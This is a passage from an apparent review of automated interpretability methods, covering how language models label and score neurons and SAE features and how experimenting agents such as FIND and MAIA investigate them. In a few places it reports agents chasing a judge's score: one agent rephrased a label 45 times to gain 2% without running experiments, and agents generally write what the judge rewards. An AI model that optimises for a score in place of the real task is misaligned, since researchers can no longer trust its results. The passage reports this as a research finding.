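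Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than labels by the open model Llama 3.1 70B, and both resembled human labels. The human comparison is limited, though, because it relies on one researcher who labelled 35 features in EleutherAI's experiment on GPT-2.

### OpenAI's simulation score

OpenAI's score compares a neuron's real activations with the ones that GPT-4 simulated from the label. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token t and $s_t$ the simulated one, the score is their correlation,

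$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}} .$$

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, even if they are all too high or too low, and 0 when they don't track the activations at all.

Most neurons hardly fire on random text, which makes a correlation hard to estimate, so the researchers also reported scores on a mixture of five strongly activating texts and five random ones. This mixture makes the labels look better than they are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that applied the method to SAEs, scores on random text alone were significantly lower, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

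Even on the mixture, neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored only 0.147 on average. Scores got worse in deeper layers and fell sharply in larger target models. In a later count of the published data, about 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8, somewhat more than OpenAI first reported. Contractors wrote the human labels that beat GPT-4's, and people were also better than GPT-4 at simulating neurons. Human raters did prefer higher-scoring labels, which is some evidence that the score measures something useful.

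OpenAI's researchers had a better test but found it too expensive to use widely. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how far its predictions moved. With m(x) for the normal predictions on text x, s(x) for the simulated activations, μ for the neuron's average activation and D for a distance between predictions, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(m(x, s(x)),\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[D(m(x, \mu),\, m(x))]} .$$

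A label scores 1 if replacing the real neuron with the simulated one leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the replacement does no better than fixing the neuron at its average activation.

The study also searched for directions that are easier to label than neurons. GPT-4 first wrote a label for a random direction and simulated the direction's activations. The researchers then held the simulation fixed, used gradient descent to adjust the direction to match it better, and repeated the cycle. The average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718. The search didn't change the weights of GPT-2 or GPT-4.

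### Detection, fuzzing and the Delphi library

Simulation is slow because the judge has to predict a number for every token. EleutherAI's open-source library Delphi, released with the work of Paulo and colleagues, treats a label as a yes-or-no classifier instead. In detection scoring, the judge uses the label to predict which passages in a set activate the feature.

Suppose the judge sees 20 activating and 20 non-activating passages, and gets 17 of the first and 15 of the second right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

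$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{17}{20} + \tfrac{15}{20}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.85 + 0.75) = 0.80 .$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on other passages, which matters when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's first tests used 50 activating passages and 20 others, so a judge that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

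A label that scores 0.80 can still be a poor tool for finding the feature in ordinary text. Suppose the feature fires in one passage in 1,000. Among a million passages, the same judge would correctly pick out 850 and wrongly pick out about 250,000, so only about one pick in 300 would be right. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate an SAE feature even lower, at under 0.01%.

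In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. For a feature that fires on idioms, a correct version of "he was over the moon to find" would mark "over the moon", and an incorrect one might mark "was" and "find". A label that names the right words but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. In EleutherAI's early tests, however, the judge largely failed to recognize the incorrect versions, even though the researchers picked the wrong tokens at random.

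Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages, and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The table gives their cost estimates for 100 passages per feature. Llama 70B is the judge in every method except the embedding method, which uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to each passage.

| Score | What the judge does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
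|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for every token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the activating passages | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Checks which passages have the right tokens marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Compares the label with whole passages | about $50 | 0.32 |

Writing labels is cheaper than checking them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million labels costs $200. Scoring a million by detection would cost about $5,900 at the rate in the table. EleutherAI had earlier put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 using previous methods. Any estimate of how much human work the method has replaced should account for the fact that labelling so many features by hand was never practical.

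SAEBench includes a version of detection, scored as the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). Researchers still used this kind of score in October 2026. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label and used it to classify ten passages on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was silent. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.5 for guessing. Changing the target's architecture can thus improve the labels more than changing the interpreter, but it requires training a new target.

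### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A high simulation score doesn't guarantee an accurate label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of these. The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases on which the neuron fired, and only 50% of those fitted the label. Combining the two rates gives an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not "2003", and another, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not "herself".

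Among these 300 labels, a higher simulation score didn't go with a better result on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong. But simulation uses five texts on which the neuron fires strongly, all containing "2000", and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the random five will expose the mistake is

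$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005 .$$

Detection with random non-activating passages has the same weakness. EleutherAI suggested drawing harder counterexamples from passages that activate similar features, but its first version didn't properly account for features that fire together.

Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza ingredients or all Italian food. Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether this covers question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A program would make clear what a label predicts, but many features that are easy to describe in English would be hard to write as a program.

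Newer models still make such mistakes. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi with Claude Haiku 4.5 to label features of Gemma 2 2B and checked the first 50 labels by hand. They rejected 19: 7 were too broad or too narrow, 7 missed that the feature was mainly about the model's output, 2 were wrong, and 3 were unclear or too long. One of the wrong labels described a feature for tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings". Another label used 89 words to list days and time ranges, while the researchers' version used 14.

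The judge can also give a careful label a low score. For a feature that fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", a human label covering all three scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne found such cases while comparing labels by humans, Delphi and an agent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that repeated testing by an agent produced better labels than a single pass.

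### When the feature misses its own concept

A poor score can result from a flaw in the label or in the feature itself. Suppose a feature is labelled "harmful requests" but fires on only some of them. The interpreter may have described the feature too broadly, or the SAE may have learned a feature that picks out an arbitrary part of the concept.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates the two cases by leaving out the label. GPT-4.1-mini writes ten new passages similar to 15 that activate a feature, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. Most of the features tested on a million-feature Gemma Scope SAE had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

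To check whether the generated passages were simply bad imitations, the researchers asked people to compare passages with a feature's known examples without knowing where the passages came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of real activating passages. So the failures usually came from features missing relevant text. Wider SAEs offer finer concepts but had lower average sensitivity. However, the researchers excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when their passages were shortened, which removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs.

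For someone who wants to use a feature as a detector, sensitivity is a more important check than the label's score.

### Describing features by their effect on output

Some features have no clear pattern in their inputs. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, a family of open language models, that fired on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Llama 3 70B identified no common pattern in the passages where the feature fired. It then used the tokens that the feature made more likely, including "her", "she" and "herself", to revise its label to cover female pronouns.

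*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) turned this into two labelling methods. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the interpreter the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. It uses only the model's weights, so it needs no activating passages. TokenChange measures the active feature's effect by running 32 short random prompts with and without the feature held at a high value, and gives the interpreter the tokens whose scores changed most.

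The researchers tested labels in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group activated it more on average, which is a lenient criterion. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one written while the researchers amplified this feature and two while they amplified others, and had to match the label to the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

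Labels written from activating passages generally did better on the input test, and output-based labels on the output test. Labels that combined all the evidence beat those from any single method on both tests, except on the input test for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. There, the best labels came from a procedure that wrote several labels from activating passages and kept the one with the highest simulation score.

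The two kinds of label can also complement each other. One feature fired in passages about business competition and promoted words about war. Together, these descriptions fit a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", though neither is sufficient alone. In a comparison of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, the two labels were similar for 41 features, described complementary aspects for 23, and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 23, the output label was a more general version of the other label.

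Output labels can also help find inputs that activate features that seem dead. The researchers took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from their output labels and promoted tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP layers. Output labels can't easily describe a feature that tracks position in a text, because no word stands for that. VocabProj also does worse in early layers.

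Describing a feature's effect requires a different score as well. In Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring, a language model reads text that the target wrote with and without amplification of the feature. The score is how much more likely the label z becomes after the amplified text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text})] - \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})] .$$

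In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Discarding every feature with a poor input label would therefore remove some whose effects are easy to describe.

Huang and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's neuron labels were poor predictors of the neurons' effects. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the relevant neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about 2000. If the neurons carried the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, though labels about numbers were an exception. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the right tokens had much more effect, so the labels were a worse guide than the raw activations. The researchers found no task on which changing a single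 neuron altered the answer, which suggests that part of the problem is using single neurons as the unit of analysis.

### High scores on random networks

Another objection is that high scores alone can't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE. On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even though a random network hasn't learned anything about language.

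Labels on random networks can be accurate. Each word in these networks still has its own fixed vector, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one particular word and is correctly labelled "the word 'return'", for example. In a control test, the researchers gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

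$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if their features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. But the control also had high entropy because its features fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy is a good sign only if the feature's label also scores well.

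The objection is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the smallest Pythia model, scores for the random versions were relatively low, and earlier work had found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores fail to show what SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the target model, which stayed trained. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, in another they could move only a limited distance, and in a third the encoder's directions were random. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Calling the second version random overstates the restriction, though, because it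 only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A unit-length direction could therefore have a learned component of up to 0.6, which can hold a lot of information in a space with thousands of dimensions.

High intervention scores may be harder to achieve. Paulo and colleagues found that these scores clearly separated a trained SAE from a randomly initialized one, although they didn't try a random target network. Detection and fuzzing remain useful for choosing between two labels for the same feature, but showing that the target has learned a concept requires comparing it with a random network or testing what the feature does.

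### Which weights change

Labelling and scoring existing units updates no weights. The target model only runs forward passes, the interpreter and judge only answer prompts, and none of the scores requires a gradient. An agent that is not allowed to train any network could therefore carry out the whole procedure on raw neurons or on a published SAE.

Training is only an addition to these methods, as in OpenAI's search for better directions. Some researchers also train the labelling model to save money. Heap and colleagues cite a team that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on its highest-scoring labels.

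## Agents that run their own experiments on a neuron or feature

A one-pass label is a guess based on the passages that the interpreter happened to see. A researcher could test the guess by writing new sentences and checking whether the unit fires on them. Language-model agents can do the same, using tools that run the target model and return the unit's activations. These agents are given a neuron or feature to study, whereas the agents that Tan and colleagues test search a whole dictionary for one.

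### How the loop works

The agent usually begins with passages that strongly activate the unit and writes one or more hypotheses about what they have in common. To test each hypothesis, it writes texts that should activate the unit and texts that shouldn't, and a tool measures the activations. The agent then revises any hypothesis whose predictions were wrong and tests again.

The most informative texts are those for which two plausible hypotheses predict different results. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a tool with four kinds of test. A positive test uses texts that fit the hypothesis, and a negative test uses similar texts that should not activate the feature. For a feature about recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" alone wasn't enough to activate it. In a contrastive test, the agent changes only the element in question.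 In a break test, it looks for any text that would refute its current hypothesis.

Some agents also steer the model with a feature to find out what the feature does. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature that their agent had linked to Spanish language and culture. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Hello, my name is" by describing a Michael at the University of Iowa. With the feature amplified, it described a Carlos who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica. The chat version changed its holiday recommendation from Italy to "España".

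The agent also needs a stopping rule. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent stops when the same label ranks first from one round to the next, its average rank barely improves, and new negative examples reveal no further false alarms. Otherwise it stops after a fixed number of rounds. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system designed for polysemantic neurons, in which agents split a neuron's behaviour into separate concepts and use measured activations to revise the explanation.

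### One feature through the loop

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published the scores for each step of their agent's work on feature 9004, from the first layer of a Gemma 2 model. The one-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting, but did not include the fact that the passages were in informal French.

For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. One of the scores is Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two groups, divided by their typical spread:

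$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{s} .$$

The one-pass label had a d of 0, so texts written to fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did. The agent's first revision added colloquial French, and d rose to 2.24, then to 2.53 with the second revision. With the third, d fell to −0.72, meaning that the controls activated the feature more, and with the fourth it was 1.39. The agent kept the second revision, which had the best average rank over seven scores, including versions of detection and fuzzing.

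The loop clearly repaired a bad label here. But the third and fourth revisions mean almost the same thing, so the large difference between their scores must come mostly from the particular texts the agent wrote. All four revisions also kept the original label's reference to technology. The agent never ranked a label that mentioned only informal French, so that reference may be left over from the first guess.

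### FIND and functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, which makes an agent hard to grade. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 purpose-built functions with known behaviour. Some do arithmetic and some rearrange letters. Others imitate neurons that respond to a concept, or components that store facts, such as the capital of each country. These are the MIT test functions that Gordon describes.

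For an imitation neuron, the researchers told an open language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word was associated with the concept and 0 if it was not. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the probabilities of these answers, the neuron's activation is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1} .$$

In one run, GPT-4 investigated a neuron for road transport. It first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. Next it tested words for emotions and vehicles, and got 0.41 for "bicycle" but 0.001 for "airplane". Then "bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing. After a last round with a motorcycle, a scooter, a helicopter, a submarine and a spaceship, GPT-4 concluded that the neuron responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is close, but the low score for "train" should have suggested road transport rather than ground transport. GPT-4 also never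 tried a word like "motorway", which concerns roads but isn't a vehicle.

A second published run went worse, even though GPT-4's experiments were good. The numeric function it was testing dropped steeply near x = 5.7, and GPT-4 measured 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7. It then reported that the drop lay between x = −6 and x = 0. The program it wrote to imitate the function returned 0.7 at x = 0, where it had measured 9.7.

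GPT-4 wrote acceptable code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. To score the verbal descriptions, a judge picked which of three examples fitted each one, so guessing would score 0.33. On the imitation neurons, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it relied on experiments alone. It scored 0.89 when it started with ten example words, whether it labelled the neuron from them in one pass or experimented further.

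The ten words helped the models a lot, because the researchers had made sure that two of them belonged to the concept. Without such help, the models tended to start with common words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a neuron for arachnids. Experiments helped more with factual relations, some of which had exceptions, such as a capital-city function that didn't work for Asian countries. On these relations, GPT-4 scored 0.74 in one pass, 0.78 from experiments alone and 0.92 with both.

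### MAIA and neurons in vision models

The same MIT group then built MAIA, an agent that studies real neurons in image models (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*). MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write programs that call a small library of Python functions. It can use them to fetch the 15 photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit an image, and measure the neuron's activation on the result. To test whether a neuron responds to bow ties or to the animals wearing them, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child, each wearing a bow tie.

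The researchers compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier system trained on human descriptions to label neurons, and with eight interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that shouldn't. From the pooled prompts for all three labels, a separate copy of GPT-4 then chose the ones that fitted each label best and worst. Pooling the prompts exposes incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, GPT-4 may choose a dog as an image that shouldn't activate the neuron, but the neuron will fire.

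The table gives the average activation on the images that should activate the neuron. Each network has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN came mostly from later layers, where neurons respond to more complex things. In the first layer of ResNet-152 they scored almost the same (7.28 and 7.23), while in the last group of layers MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. In the group before that, MAIA did no better than MILAN, and the experts scored twice as high as either. But the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so their scores for single layers are based on very few neurons.

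MAIA also labelled 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels were known. Human judges preferred its labels to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83%, so the claim that MAIA matched the experts is less secure than the 53% result alone suggests.

A practical task gave a better test of whether experimenting helps. An image classifier had learned to recognize four dog breeds partly by their usual backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and selected 22 that seemed to respond to one breed whatever the background. The researchers trained a new final classifier on those 22, and accuracy on images with unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 73% to 84%. In the published version, Rott Shaham and colleagues report that accuracy was 69% when GPT-4V instead chose neurons by labelling a fixed set of images. Since both procedures used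 the same language model, the difference is good evidence that the experiments helped.

MAIA also showed confirmation bias. When it generated an image that activated the neuron more than any photograph had, it sometimes stopped experimenting and based its conclusion on that image alone. In one case, a single underwater scene led to a label that was far too specific. The instructions may have encouraged this by having MAIA update its hypotheses only if activations were higher than in earlier experiments. As a partial remedy, MAIA could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without being given the hypotheses.

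The image tools also failed. The editor couldn't replace a person with a vase, for example, and the generator had trouble producing a flagpole without a flag. MAIA then drew conclusions about an image that didn't match its prompt. A better image generator improved the results. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that people still had to supervise the agent.

Later researchers used the same design with a different model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reuse variables from its earlier experiments.

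### Revised labels against one-pass labels

In 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested whether such a loop improves labels for language model features. For each Gemma 2 feature, a model wrote a label in one pass from strongly activating passages, then revised it up to four times based on experiments. The researchers ranked each feature's labels on the seven scores. A revised label came first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

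These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each original label competed against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would come first

$$\tfrac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and Claude's is only two features above it. With GPT-4o mini, the original label did better than an equal share: it came first for 34% of features in one layer and 39% in another, more often than any single revision. The first revision came first for only 6% and 9%.

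Choosing the best of five labels may still be worthwhile, but to show that the experiments improved the labels, the researchers would need to compare them with five labels written without experiments. The scores also have two problems. The researchers used them both to guide the revisions and to choose the winner. And in the study's version of fuzzing, the researchers marked one or two random words in an activating passage and gave credit when the judge said those words caused the activation, although random words usually don't.

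*Multi-shot AutoInterp*, presented at ICLR 2026, studied agents that test their explanations of SAE features on new texts. On features that are difficult to interpret, the agents predicted activations with 7.7% greater accuracy than current automated methods. They also explained some features that the researchers had found opaque, including one that fires on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. The researchers argue that many seemingly uninterpretable features may only need more than one attempt. They concentrated on difficult features, so the gain may be smaller on a random sample, where many one-pass labels are already good.

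### Delphi, an agent and human experts on the same features

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from the agent they built in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They designed it to correct the kinds of fault they had found in 19 of 50 Delphi labels. To avoid labels that were too broad or too narrow, the agent could run the four kinds of test and sample passages from the whole range of activation strengths. For features that mainly affect the output, it could look up the tokens each feature promoted and steer with the feature. It could also score a draft label and save observations for later.

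The features came from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the automated labels. Interpretability researchers labelled the same features by hand on Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. The table gives average scores for the 27 features that all three had labelled.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
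| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |

Delphi and the agent were practically tied, and their scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features. The embedding score was nearly the same for all three methods. Without it, the experts would average 58%, the agent 79% and Delphi 82%.

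The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, labelling all 16,000 or so features in this dictionary would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000, whereas one-pass labels would cost a few dollars at Paulo and colleagues' estimated price. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent cost $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, or an estimated $0.12 with GPT-5.4. It used about 17,000 tokens per feature, while long runs of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used 60,000 to 350,000.

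### Why careful human labels scored badly

The experts tried to describe everything that activated a feature. The strongest activations often seem to follow a neat pattern, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier. A label that covers these needs qualifications, and the judge often makes mistakes when it has to apply them all to a short passage. This happened with the human label for "so far" and similar phrases.

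One expert label described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label worked when Parkhamchuk and Payne tested it by hand, but a judge using it scored 30.5% on detection. Guessing would score about 50%, so the judge must have been applying the label wrongly.

A label that correctly describes a feature's effect can still score poorly on detection. An expert found that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That label is little help in predicting which passages activate the feature, so it scored 55%. Delphi's label described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%, but missed the feature's effect. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind, and that every automated method they tried gets them wrong.

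The agent had a steering tool for these features but rarely used it, because steering results didn't raise its scores. *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this with an agent that studies both what activates a feature and how the feature changes the output, and describes the feature as a mapping from one to the other.

### Did the agent add little, or did the score miss it?

There is good evidence that the agent investigated poorly. It forgot early findings and kept refining bad hypotheses instead of starting again. In several runs it found a correct explanation but later replaced it with a worse one. For one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without running another experiment. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

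But that script's win is also a reason to doubt the score, because the script didn't investigate anything. The agent did its best work on features that Delphi had mislabeled. Delphi labeled one feature as responding to the word "on", and the agent correctly traced it to nouns related to television. In another feature, the agent found a pattern involving paragraph breaks that Delphi had missed. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's labels shorter and easier to read.

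They argue that the quality of the SAE features limits the scores, because no single sentence can describe a messy feature well. The best available label scored 92% on average for features concentrated on one token, but only 77% for the most diffuse ones. This gap is consistent with their explanation, but it could also arise because the judge struggles with complicated labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and judged the automated labels, so it may have favoured its own phrasing.

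The tie doesn't settle whether the agent's labels were better than Delphi's. The score penalizes some correct information, so the agent's labels could be better despite the equal scores. But the examples in the agent's favour come from features where Delphi was already known to have failed, and the researchers reported no blind comparison of the two sets of labels by human raters. The agent also received the score as feedback, and its labels became more like Delphi's as the researchers revised its instructions, so the experiment can't show what it would have written with a different target.

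### Why the studies disagree

The studies differed in how much their agents could improve on labels based on examples alone. Someone who sees ten passages can easily label a feature that fires on one word, and experiments can only confirm that label. MAIA gained most in later layers, and *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports its gain on difficult features. In FIND, experiments added nothing to a good set of examples for simple concepts, but they helped with factual relations.

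They also measured different things. In the dog-breed task, a wrong choice of neurons lowered a classifier's accuracy on new images, so a label couldn't score well just by sounding right to a judge. Detection and fuzzing give higher scores to labels that a language model can apply quickly to a short passage. An agent that discovers an exception or an effect on the output may score no higher on these tests, or even lower.

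The comparisons also differ in fairness. FIND's agent looked weak when it had to start without examples, and four extra chances partly explain why Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent looked strong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison for components of circuits. It gives a one-pass system, Claude Opus 4.1, the results of every available tool on a fixed set of prompts, so an agent has to gain from choosing its own experiments, not just from seeing more data.

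### What replaces learning

These agents investigate a unit without changing any weights, as in one-pass labelling, and they don't need gradients, even for steering. The loop also works on raw neurons, without an SAE. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on 14 neurons from a small model trained to have few connections, and the labels predicted activations on new prompts with 75% accuracy on average.

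Both the FIND and MAIA teams trained models other than the agents themselves. Besides its judge, the FIND team trained small networks to serve as some of the test functions. The MAIA team trained the new dog classifier after MAIA had chosen the neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that open models did much worse than GPT-4V when used to run MAIA, and thought that fine-tuning might help. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using MAIA with vision-language models that run locally.

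The agent improves during a run only through what it can read. MAIA must record its results in a log, because anything it leaves out is unavailable to later experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent made useful observations early in long runs but then omitted them from the final label. Its labels improved consistently once it could save observations and recall them before writing the label.

Score feedback does part of the job of a training signal and causes a similar problem. As in training, the agent learns to write what the judge rewards, though here it learns only within its context. The researchers also learned from the scores and rewrote the agent's instructions between runs, and those changes carried over from one feature to the next.

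## Agents that search for features and explain circuits

The agents described so far start with a neuron or feature and look for a description that fits it. An auditor often needs to do the reverse, starting with a concept that matters, such as medication doses, and looking for the feature that best represents it. Explaining a whole behaviour is harder still, because it requires describing what each part of a circuit contributes to it.

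### Searching a dictionary for one concept

Tan and colleagues built SAEScientist-Bench to measure how well agents search for features. Each of its 20 tasks gives the agent a concept and a layer of Gemma 2 9B, either 9 or 20, and the agent must submit one of the 131,072 features in the published Gemma Scope dictionary for that layer. Three concepts appear at both layers, so the tasks cover 17 concepts in total, including cats, Turkish and tax filing.

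The agent writes texts and sends them to a tool, which returns either the features that activate most strongly or the activations of features the agent specifies. Good searches include near misses, which are texts that resemble examples of the concept but aren't about it. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that scored 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.54. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Claude chose another that hardly responded to either phrase.

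An evaluator then compares the submitted feature with a reference feature for the same concept. It uses 20 texts that the agent hasn't seen: eight that express the concept, eight near misses and four unrelated ones. The overall score is the average of three parts.

The rank score shows how prominent the feature is among all those in the dictionary. If $r$ is its average rank on the eight texts that express the concept, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference feature's, then

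$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\, r_{\text{ref}}}{r + r_{\text{ref}}} .$$

The selectivity score uses the AUROC. This is the share of pairs, each made of one text with the concept and one without, in which the text with the concept activates the feature more:

$$\text{Selectivity} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1) .$$

For the steering score, Gemma answers 20 ordinary instructions while steered with the feature. GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in the answers, from 0 to 4. The gain g is the average rating minus the rating without steering or with a random direction, whichever is higher:

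$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max(0,\ g/4) .$$

Suppose the reference feature ranks 4th on average and the agent's feature ranks 12th. The rank score is 100 × 8/16 = 50. An AUROC of 0.95 gives a selectivity score of 90, and a steering gain of 1.2 points gives a steering score of 30. The overall score is (50 + 90 + 30)/3 = 56.7. The rank formula is severe, since a feature that ranks 12th out of 131,072 loses half the marks.

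Ten agents attempted every task three times. The table compares the reference features with the best agent on each measure.

| Measure | Reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

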